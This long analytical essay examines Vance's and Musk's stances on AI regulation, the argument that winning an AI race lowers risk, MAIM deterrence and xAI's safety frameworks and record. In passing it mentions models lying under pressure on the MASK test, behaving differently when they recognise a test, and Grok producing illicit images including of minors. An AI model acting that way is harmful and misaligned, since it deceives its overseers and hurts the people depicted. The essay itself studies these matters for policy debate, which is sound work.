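| Predators using chatbots to reach children | Senate hearing, July 2024 | None; he warned against overregulation |
| Surveillance and propaganda by authoritarian governments | Paris, February 2025 | Protect American AI and chips from theft |
| Consumer fraud | Reply on X, February 2025 | Keep rival countries from getting ahead |
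| Lost jobs | Paris and Rome, 2025 | Higher productivity; a voice for workers in federal policy |
| Isolation and attachment to chatbots | Rome, May 2025 | Moral leadership from the Church |
| Damage to human dignity | Praise of the encyclical, May 2026 | Moral leadership from the Church |
| Machines deciding whom to kill | Air Force Academy, 2026 | Keep those decisions with humans |
| Extreme inequality | Samford, December 2026 | Americans' own decisions |
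| Censorship by means of AI | Samford, December 2026 | A federal law protecting free speech |
| Loss of human control | Samford, December 2026 | Remember that people must be in charge |

The only new law in the right-hand column is on free speech. None of the remedies is a rule for frontier AI, and the remedy for loss of control is the vaguest.

Vance does not seem to have endorsed the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The case that he takes it seriously depends on three remarks, none of which shows that he does. He had read *AI 2027*, but so had many people who rejected it. He spoke of Americans being enslaved to Chinese AI, but that would be a catastrophe that other people inflicted on the country. When he said "if we make it through this successfully", he was comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. He also dismissed Skynet and said that superintelligence will be fine.

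Whether or not he is right, Vance is therefore not really inconsistent in the way Musk appears to be. He holds that AI brings many serious harms, that none of them is likely to end civilization, and that safety rules would help large companies more than the public.

Galbraith doubts that Vance's worries are genuine. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (2026) describes his stance as a "half-skeptical act" and a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trumpism. His warnings do tend to suit the audience. He spoke about dignity when discussing the pope, killing machines to new officers and satanic influences to a Christian podcaster, and he emphasized inequality after his party lost an election. But some of these concerns, especially those about wages and family life, go back well before the 2028 campaign was in view, so ambition may better explain when he raises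 them than whether he holds them.

### What he would rely on instead of regulation

Vance has never set out his alternative in one place, but his remarks fit together into an argument. Many of the harms that trouble him come from what people choose to do with AI, such as confiding in a chatbot or asking it for advice about a marriage. The law is poorly suited to governing such choices, and churches have long experience with them. Workers benefit from new machines when employers cannot replace them with cheaper labor, so limits on immigration and offshoring should help workers bargain for a share of the gains. American leadership in AI prevents rival governments from putting the technology to its worst uses.

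The first part is persuasive about users but much less so about companies. A teenager's attachment to a chatbot depends partly on how the developer designed the chatbot, and a law could forbid certain designs for children without giving anyone moral instruction. Vance's own worry about chatbots that don't serve a child's interests is a complaint about a product, and governments regularly regulate products.

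Vance's position on workers depends on employers still needing them. He objects to cheap labor because it lets companies avoid paying Americans properly. AI could become the cheapest labor of all, and closing the border would not keep it out. His warning about wage slaves suggests that he has seen this problem, but a seat at the table gives workers little bargaining power if employers no longer need their labor.

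Vance also has the authority to do more than make appeals. In 2026 he told Michael Knowles that the economy is "a tool to service the dignity of the human person", according to The Daily Wire's *JD Vance Lays Out Post-Trump Conservative Vision in Interview With Michael Knowles*. When Douthat asked him that June what was Christian about the administration, he pointed to government action, including tariffs, tax policy and a larger child tax credit. He evidently believes that the state can serve moral ends in trade and family policy, so his claim that government is not equipped to lead on AI needs a better defense than he has given.

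The pope also sides with Vance's Catholic critics. Vance looks to the Church for moral leadership in place of government action, but Leo used that leadership to ask governments to act. In his 2026 book *Communion*, Vance complains that too many American Catholics treat the pope as "a political figure to be criticized or praised according to their whims". Douthat read him that passage in *JD Vance on the Morality of the Trump Administration*. In his interviews that spring, Vance himself praised the encyclical but not its call for international regulation.

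## The argument that winning the race reduces the risk

Vance used part of the race argument when he said that Americans might end up enslaved to Chinese AI if only the United States paused. The argument is that if someone is bound to build a dangerous technology, it matters a great deal who does, and a rule that slows the careful side could make everyone less safe.

In the company version of the argument, nobody can stop AI, so a careful developer should lead. In the national version, the United States must win the race against China. The two versions need separate evidence because either could be true without the other. For example, xAI could be safer than OpenAI even if an American victory over China made no difference to the risk.

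### Musk's reasons for joining

Musk applied this argument to companies in July 2023, days after he launched xAI. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with humanlike mental abilities, was going to happen, which left him "two choices, either be a spectator or a participant". He said a spectator could not do much to influence the outcome. *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing* (Hagy, 2023) also quotes him as saying that nobody should want "a unipolar world where one company dominates in AI".

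He repeated the point to the startup investor Y Combinator in June 2025. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Tesla Works Closely With xAI*, he had been slow to work on AI because he did not want to "make Terminator real", but then realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not".

At the launch of Grok 4 about three weeks later, Musk called the model "the smartest AI in the world" and the speed of progress "in some ways a little terrifying" (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). According to Engadget (2025), he said the most important thing for safety was that AI seek the truth. He compared AI to a "super genius child" who will eventually outsmart its parents but whom they can raise to be truthful and honorable. He also said at the launch that he would want to be alive to see advanced AI even if it turned out badly. That remark fits the race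 argument poorly, because wanting to watch AI develop is no reason to think that his taking part makes a bad outcome less likely.

Musk's statements combine two ideas about how taking part in the race could help. One is that the safest developer should win, and the other is that the field needs more competitors so that no developer wins outright. In his 2026 testimony against OpenAI, he cited both safety and the fear of control by companies like Google as reasons for making it a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*.

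These ideas conflict. A developer with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test, but every strong new competitor makes such a lead less likely. Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google, then started xAI because he did not trust OpenAI, and each time he added a competitor. Each company can sincerely believe that it is the safest, but they cannot all be right.

The company version also depends on the new entrant being safer. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). By August 2026 Grok was "falling behind", according to a headline on The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*. A company that is behind can still influence the industry, but it has no lead that would give it time to be cautious.

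### America against China

The best-known statement of the national version is *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his claims that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage" and that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Aschenbrenner also worried about losing control of AI, and he argued that winning the race would lower this existential risk because a healthy lead would give the United States room to make the technology safe.

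Trump's officials have usually given other reasons for winning the race, none of which is a reason to think that winning makes a catastrophe less likely. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing "a race to achieve global dominance". It says that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits, and that America must win this race as it won the space race. Sacks said that the United States had to win to remain the leading power, according to the law firm Katten.

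Trump's remarks in 2026 were similar. In May he postponed an order on AI and cybersecurity because, he said, "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him telling reporters in Ireland on September 13 that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that people asking for guardrails were "bringing up things that won't happen". If he thinks the disaster won't happen, he doesn't need to argue that winning would prevent it.

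The safety version is more common among the heads of AI companies, including some outside the tech right. Altman wrote in February 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence, one that does not act as its makers intend, could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that he and Amodei have both argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing advanced AI first.

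The national version of the argument fits Musk poorly. In September 2017 he wrote that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3", in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. That summer he had told the governors that regulation would not drive the industry to China. In July 2023 he explained to two members of Congress why he thought China might join an international framework for AI, according to NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, 'Superintelligence,' and China*. In 2026 he proposed testing that would involve both countries. He did tell Cruz in 2025 that America would probably win, but that was a forecast. He seems to have mostly treated the race between nations as a danger to manage, so it is hard to explain his support for Trump by a belief that America must win whatever the risks.

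### Four premises

For winning to reduce existential risk, roughly four things have to be true:

1. Someone will build advanced AI whether or not the careful side does.
2. The careful side is less likely than its rival to cause a disaster, even when it is hurrying.
3. A lead gives the careful side time to make its systems safe.
4. The careful side will use the time for that purpose.

Many people in the industry accept the first premise. Aidan Gomez, who heads the AI company Cohere, called the 2023 pause "not plausibly implementable", according to Fortune. But developers may be willing to stop if the others do. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts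 from this exchange. If the exchange reflects what the companies want, they keep developing AI partly because each expects the others to continue, and that expectation could change.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe supporters of racing as seeing a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, but if only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing is so risky even for the winner that it isn't the best response to a rival who holds back. They concede that it may be justified against a rival who is certain to race, but they don't think China's conduct is certain, and they point out that an American race would make a Chinese one more likely.

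The premise that the careful side is safer means different things for companies and countries. In a race between companies, the careful side is mostly the one that tests more thoroughly and would delay a release. In a race between countries, people usually worry about tyranny. A democracy may be less likely to use superintelligence to dominate everyone else, but its form of government will not keep a badly designed system under control.

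Proponents have a good safety argument for staying at the frontier. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to control them, and such models could eventually do some of the safety research themselves, so slowing the frontier might slow safety work too. But a race also shortens the time between discovering a problem in one model and training the next, so this argument supports access to powerful models more than it supports building them as fast as possible.

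### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how far the argument can go. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the careful side wins with probability *p* and then causes a disaster with probability *a*, while the rival, if it wins, causes one with probability *b*. The total risk is:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Racing raises *p* to *p′*, because the careful side is more likely to win, and *a* to *a′*, because that side takes less care. If *b* stays the same, racing lowers the total risk only when *p′*(*b* − *a′*) is greater than *p*(*b* − *a*). The higher chance of winning has to more than make up for the smaller difference in safety between the two sides.

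| | Chance the careful side wins | Risk if it wins | Risk if the rival wins | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No racing | 40% | 5% | 20% | 14% |
| Racing, with some loss of care | 60% | 8% | 20% | 12.8% |
| Racing, with a larger loss of care | 60% | 12% | 20% | 15.2% |
| Racing, and the rival also takes less care | 60% | 8% | 25% | 14.8% |

The break-even value of *a′* is 10 percent, so in this example the careful side can double its own risk of disaster before racing becomes a mistake. The argument can therefore be sound. But if the rival responds by cutting corners too, and *b* rises to 25 percent, the break-even value falls to about 6.7 percent. Racing would then reduce the risk only if the careful side stayed almost as careful as before.

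The result also depends on what counts as a disaster. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would probably lead to a permanent world tyranny should use a much higher *b*. If *b* is 40 percent, the total risk is 26 percent without racing and 23.2 percent with racing and *a′* at 12 percent. Much of the disagreement over the national version is about *b*, and people who fear Chinese domination more than they fear AI can consistently accept a great deal of carelessness at home.

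### Why racers cut corners

The calculation takes the loss of care as given. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, tried to work out how large it would be. Their model has these parts:

- Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, *μ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
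- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
- The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

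In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and taking a win from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team could also cause a disaster when it would have won anyway, and the chance of this rises by the same tiny amount divided by *n*. The expected gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so the risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*.

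The percentages in the table are the chance of disaster in a race where capability can vary twice as much as safety (*μ* = 2). They are calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
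| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually doesn't either, but when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Knowing about capability makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

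These results count against Musk's case for joining as one more competitor, but they give the race argument some support on another point. When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level in the model equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to complete safety, so a large enough lead makes the leader safe. The teams differ only in capability, though, so the model can't show whether a more conscientious team would stay careful. It also treats the race as a one-off contest, in which no team can see a rival slow down and respond.

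Fudenberg and Koh supply that missing part with a model in which two companies keep advancing their technology until each decides to stop for good. More advanced technology brings a company more profit, but pushing the frontier forward adds to the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. For example, if another month of development would raise a company's future profits by 1 percent but add a 2 percent chance of disaster, the company would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can immediately see whether the other has stopped, both stop by the time the danger outweighs the gain in this way, even though they care only about profit.

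If each company would learn only much later that its rival had stopped, both may race until disaster strikes, because stopping first would not soon lead the other to stop. Both may also race to disaster if each thinks the other is quite likely to be a fanatic who will never stop. With moderate trust, the companies may either stop immediately or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. Faster detection can occasionally do harm, because each company may wait for the other to stop first, but very fast detection makes stopping much easier to sustain.

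The two papers' findings about information are compatible because they concern different kinds of information. In the older model, teams become more reckless when they learn how capable their rivals are, while in the newer one, companies need to know whether their rivals have stopped. A government that wanted an agreement with China would need to know whether its own companies had stopped before it could prove anything to Beijing. Reports on training runs and large computing clusters, which Biden's order required, are one way to find out.

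*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a third, gloomier model, in which the prospect of coming second reduces the value of waiting so much that the players keep racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. This could describe Musk's fatalism rather well. If so, his fear, however sincere, would have had no effect on how fast he built.

### Deterrence in place of victory

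In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang reject the national race even though they expect AI to decide the balance of power. Hendrycks advised xAI on safety, Schmidt had run Google, and Wang then headed Scale AI, so none of them was hostile to the industry.

Their main objection is that a rival would act before it lost the race. If the United States came close to building a superintelligence, China would have a strong reason to sabotage the project, because a system the United States could control would leave China facing domination, and one it could not control might destroy China along with everyone else. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

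A state would begin the sabotage by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training or make its chips fail. If that was not enough, it could openly attack data centers or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and finally with missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are much easier to carry out than to prevent, since burying a giant data center would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They want governments to agree on which projects would justify an attack, build data centers away from cities, and accept inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

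They also give a reason to doubt that a hurried winner would be safe. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if a country lets AI systems carry out AI research at full speed without people. They contrast the risks that a frightened government might accept in a race with the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when scientists worried about igniting the atmosphere. Musk's usual estimate of 10 to 20 percent is more than 30,000 times that limit.

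Deterrence also has serious problems. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a launch is unmistakable, whereas a dangerous training run may look like any other. A government that misjudged a rival's progress could attack too early or too late, and the rival might respond with something worse than sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the main dangers of a race to AGI, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose to stabilize the situation with a version of the same threat. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that the threat exists whether or not anyone wants it. If so, the race argument is weaker, because a lead that a rival can destroy does not give the leader much extra time.

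### How large the American lead is

The race argument against rules depends on the size of America's lead, which the administration has mostly asserted without evidence. In 2025 the White House claimed that America led the world in data center construction, computing hardware and models. In May 2026 Trump said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody", and he claimed a lead again in September. He may well be right, but he was also using the lead as a reason to reject rules, and nobody can work out from a general claim to be ahead how many months the country could spend on testing without losing its lead.

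Hendrycks and colleagues cite analyses that find a correlation of more than 95 percent between the computing power used to build a model and its performance on standard tests. If that relationship holds, better chips and more data centers should keep American developers ahead. But the lead also depends on security. Many of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, within reach of the Chinese military, and smugglers can divert others through third countries. A rival can also skip years of work by stealing a finished model's weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues think most AI companies are easy to spy on.

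The size of the American lead creates a dilemma for opponents of rules. If the lead is large, the United States has time for some safety testing. If it is tiny, winning will not give American developers much time to make their systems safe. The argument that rules would squander the lead is strongest when the lead is moderate. Yet *IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) finds that when the rewards of technological leadership are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. In the paper's proposed bargain, the country that is behind gives up one dangerous technology in exchange for other discoveries, and it can start racing again if the leader breaks the agreement. A moderate lead may therefore also be the best position from which to negotiate.

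Advocates of racing could answer that a lead is most valuable just before AI becomes truly dangerous, and that using it up on today's models would waste it. This is a fair point, but it requires a way to recognize that moment. Stanciuc reported that by September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist was saying no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Trump, meanwhile, spoke only of preserving the lead. The fourth premise requires someone to use it up, and he has not named any condition under which he would.

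### Whether it justifies removing safety rules

Even if all four premises are true, the argument only counts against rules that add more risk by slowing the careful side than they remove by making its AI safer. In the illustrative example, racing with *a′* at 8 percent gives a total risk of 12.8 percent. Suppose a testing rule reduced *a′* to 6 percent but slowed American developers and cut their chance of winning from 60 to 58 percent. The total risk would fall to about 11.9 percent. The rule would still reduce the total risk if it cut their chance of winning to 52 percent.

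So it matters how much each rule burdens developers, and the federal rules that Trump removed burdened them little. Biden's order never made developers wait for permission. One of the reports it required was on how they protected their models' weights, which anyone worried about China should have wanted to know. By the time Trump postponed his own order in May 2026, the leading American models were already going through voluntary testing at CAISI. Technology companies broadly supported testing, according to Axios, so they evidently did not think it would let China win the race.

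A more rigorous case for deregulation would argue that light rules can lead to burdensome ones. Reporting duties can grow into licensing, and each of the fifty states can impose its own tests. Those are reasonable objections to heavy or conflicting rules, and they support a single federal standard with limits written into the law. The Action Plan instead repeated the call to revoke Biden-era rules that might impede innovation, according to GRIP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan entitled Winning the Race*. An official who accepted the race argument for the sake of safety would also have asked how much each rule reduced the danger.

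Hendrycks and colleagues are blunter about a fully hands-off policy. They describe people who oppose any required testing for fear that China will win, but who also oppose limits on selling chips abroad, in some cases because they think such limits could lead to a one-world government. As a national security strategy, they write, this is "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy". Their objection to the combination is convincing, because a country that expects to be safer by being ahead has little reason to sell its rival the means of catching up, and it should also want to know whether its own models are safe.

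## Commercial interest and the safety record of Musk's AI company

The case for joining the AI race depends on the newcomer being more careful than its rivals. Musk has controlled xAI since he founded it in 2023, and he could hire safety researchers, publish test results or hold back a model without anyone else's approval. The company's safety record is therefore a better test of his beliefs than anything he says in an interview.

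### Safety frameworks and their deadlines

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Each company would say how much risk it considered intolerable, and would stop developing or releasing a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The frameworks were due by the Paris summit in February 2025.

xAI (2025) dated its first draft February 10, the day the Paris summit opened. The draft covered only future models "not currently in development", which left out every version of Grok that the company was already selling or building. A second draft, which xAI (2025) dated February 20, had the same limit and the same promise of an update within three months. That deadline passed without an update. Dataconomy (2025), which reported the delay in May, also cited a study by the ratings group SaferAI that called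 xAI's risk management "very weak".

In July the company released Grok 4 without a safety report. Fortune (2025) explained that safety testing matters because a developer that finds its model could help someone make biological weapons may need to add safeguards. Without a report, outsiders can't tell what the developer found or whether it responded. In August, about six weeks after the release, xAI published its final framework and its first safety report, which it called a model card.

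In its final framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the questions it was meant to refuse in an internal set on biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

The limit on dangerous questions is a real restriction, though a persistent user might get around it. If a model answered 4 percent of such requests and each attempt were independent, 17 attempts would give a user an even chance of getting an answer. The honesty limit is much weaker, and it was the only number in the framework that dealt with losing control of AI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objected that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". The limit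 is also hard to defend by Musk's own standard. He had said in July that truth-seeking was the most important thing for AI safety, but the limit allowed his company to release a model that lied in 49 out of 100 tests.

xAI said it planned to add more thresholds, and pointed out that realistic tests are hard to build because a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Other developers have the same problem. But xAI also described exact scenarios for losing control as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", six months after Musk had put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. A person can consistently think that a disaster is fairly likely without knowing what form it will take. Someone who believed this and owned an AI company would still have a strong reason to spend heavily on finding out.

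The dates of xAI's frameworks are revealing when set beside the deadlines that other people imposed.

| Date of framework | What xAI published | Nearby deadline |
|---|---|---|
| February 10, 2025 | Draft covering future models only | Paris summit, the date agreed in Seoul |
| August 20, 2025 | Final framework with two numerical limits | EU rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2 |
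| December 31, 2025 | Renamed and revised framework | California's SB 53 took effect the next day |
| June 30, 2026 | Framework using the EU's categories of risk | EU enforcement was due to begin on August 2 |

xAI missed only one deadline, the one it set for itself. This is decent evidence for Musk's 2017 claim to the governors that companies in a race need an outside authority to make them careful.

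In the latest version, xAI (2026) made a firmer promise to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and to complete its evaluations before any public release. But the section on judging those risks has no numbers, so outsiders would find the new promise harder to check than the old limits. xAI also kept the sentence calling loss-of-control scenarios speculative.

### Outside grades and the safety team

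The most recent independent grades are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven researchers and policy experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They relied on public evidence up to June 3 and on the companies' answers to a survey, and the institute averaged their assessments. xAI scored 0.65 on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth nothing. It fell from fourth place to seventh, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades to xAI and three of its American competitors:

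| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | D+ | D |
| Overall | C+ | C | D+ | F |

Five other companies also got an F for existential safety, so the grade doesn't set xAI apart from most of the industry. The reviewers' specific criticisms are more damaging. They found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team", no test data on whether xAI's models could automate AI research, and no procedure for how a breached threshold would affect the decision to release a model. The June framework addresses the last criticism on paper, but it came too late for the reviewers to consider.

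xAI did not answer the survey, as NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* noted, so the company may do some safety work that the reviewers could not see. The institute also worries about extinction more than most of the industry does, and an AI company could reasonably object to its priorities. Musk is badly placed to make that objection. He gave the institute $10 million and signed its pause letter, and one of the seven reviewers founded Encode, which sponsored the California bill he endorsed.

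By February 2026 the members of xAI's safety team had left. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger thezvi summarizes Musk's response as saying that safety teams are powerless and exist to reassure outsiders, and that at xAI "everyone's job is safety". Musk had a point about powerless teams, since the institute's reviewers wanted OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its own safety advisers. But Musk ran xAI and could have given a safety team the power to block a release.

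The same blogger, a harsh critic of Musk, concluded from the podcast that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AI systems that follow them are conscious and intelligent. If that reading is fair, Musk had come close to the view held by Larry Page that Musk says ended their friendship.

xAI also failed to deal with a much simpler danger. In early 2026 Grok was producing illicit images "en masse, sometimes of minors", according to Social Media Today's *Assessing the Safety of AI Projects*. This was not an existential risk, and no difficult research stood in the way of preventing it. Dataconomy had mentioned in May 2025 that Grok would undress photos of women on request, so the company had more than seven months to fix the problem before the scandal. That July it sued Minnesota over the state's ban on such tools. A company can object to a badly drafted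 law and still prevent the abuse, but xAI had been slow to do so when the choice was its own.

### The chapter of the EU code that xAI signed

The European Union published a voluntary code in July 2025 to help developers comply with its AI law. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models. On July 31 xAI announced that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists no other company as having signed only part of the code. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed all of it, and Meta is not on the list.

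xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the law and code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Refusing the other chapters did not release xAI from the law itself. The company still had to meet the transparency and copyright duties, but without the legal certainty that signatories get.

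This looks like the choice of someone who wants governments to deal with catastrophic risks and leave the rest alone, which would also explain his support for SB 1047. But a company that wanted to keep its training data secret would make the same choice. The transparency chapter has a form for documenting how a developer built its model, and the copyright chapter requires a policy on using other people's work. Five months later xAI sued California to avoid publishing a summary of its training data. Signing the safety chapter required relatively little of xAI at that point, because it was already committed to publishing a safety framework and the Commission could not enforce the rules for another year.

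The most useful evidence that xAI signed the safety chapter on principle would be a case in which it delayed or withheld a model because of the chapter when a rival was about to release one. Evidence that xAI's representatives in Brussels privately tried to weaken the chapter before the company signed it would count against principle. So would minimal disclosure under the "alternative adequate means" by which xAI must now meet its transparency duties, because a company that objected only to the code's drafting could still tell regulators as much as its competitors do. The safety record of the following year suggests that xAI acted out of commercial interest, since a company that signed out of conviction would probably not have lost its safety team within seven months.

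### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years, and he accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another cofounder, of turning it into a moneymaking business without his knowledge. Platformer reported that he asked the court to remove both men from their positions and sought as much as $134 billion, which he said he would donate to the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. His promise to donate the money is evidence against simple greed as a motive. But losing its leaders and that much money would have crippled OpenAI, which was xAI's main competitor. OpenAI called the suit a "jealous" attack.

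Brockman testified about talks, held before Musk left in 2018, to create a for-profit company. According to Platformer, he said Musk had demanded a majority stake because he needed $80 billion to start a city on Mars. When Brockman resisted, Musk allegedly said he could start another AI company with a single tweet. Brockman also said he and Ilya Sutskever had not wanted Musk as chief executive because Musk didn't know AI and they doubted he would spend the time to learn.

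If this is true, Musk did not object to profit as such in 2017, and his later complaint was partly that other people controlled the company and earned the money. However, Brockman was a defendant with a $30 billion stake in OpenAI, and Musk's lawyer confronted him with a journal entry in which he had asked himself what would "take me to $1B". The demand for a majority stake doesn't settle whether Musk's fear was sincere, because he regarded a Mars colony as protection against human extinction, and someone who distrusts everyone else with AI will want to control it himself. If accurate, the testimony does show that he thought his own control was an adequate safeguard.

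Musk raised safety in his testimony, but the danger of extinction did not decide the case. On May 18 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he knew of the restructuring plans as early as 2021, which put his 2024 lawsuit outside the three-year limit (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026). The jury was only advisory (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict immediately. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026).

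Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal. He lost because of a deadline, so the verdict is very weak evidence of whose account of OpenAI's early years was right.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and a new source of income

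SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026. On May 6, while Musk was suing one competitor, SpaceX agreed to lease another, Anthropic, all of Colossus 1, the Memphis data center that xAI had built to train Grok. Dastin and Soni (2026) reported that Colossus 1 housed more than 220,000 Nvidia processors. xAI had moved its training to a newer site, Colossus 2.

Musk's opinion of Anthropic changed almost as quickly:

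- In February he called its models "misanthropic and evil" and accused them of bias against white people, Asians, heterosexuals and men.
- In May, after meeting its staff, he said that nobody there had "set off my evil detector".
- In July he wrote, "I was clearly wrong about Anthropic," and called it the leader in AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Chief Elon Musk Says Anthropic Is ‘Clear AI Leader’*.
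- On November 18 he told the New York Times' DealBook Summit that its people seemed "good" and "principled".

Musk may have changed his mind after meeting people at Anthropic. But he told the DealBook audience that he had known many of them at OpenAI, so he could have asked about their principles before calling their work evil. Analysts who spoke to Roytburg (2026) for *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* gave a commercial explanation. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public and wanted a famous customer, and Grok could not use all of the data center's capacity. One analyst estimated that Grok brought in less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

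Anthropic initially agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reported that by November the companies' agreements allowed for up to $120.5 billion of spending into 2029, and that Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it had all the capacity. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the customer behind 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue.

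One safety argument for the lease is that, if the most careful developer ought to lead, renting computers to the company with the best safety grades does more good than using them for Grok. Musk said he had vetted Anthropic first. He also wrote in May that SpaceX could reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity", though Roytburg found it unclear whether the contract contained such a clause. In July he promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that hurt it badly. In November he said he would end the contracts if it did something "really terrible for the world". But according to Anthropic's filing, neither side could cancel during initial periods lasting until early 2027, and cancelling after that required 90 days' notice. Unless the contracts also have an emergency clause, Musk could not have stopped a dangerous system quickly enough for his threat to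 be much of a safeguard.

The lease gave Musk a new financial interest in AI policy. He told DealBook that Anthropic would probably want another 10 gigawatts of computing power, more than 30 times the capacity of Colossus 1. Severe limits on what AI systems may do could leave Anthropic unable to use the extra capacity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Names 2 Anthropic Favorites Ahead Of Its IPO*. Before the lease, a rule that slowed Anthropic would have helped xAI catch up, but now SpaceX could lose its largest customer because of such a rule.

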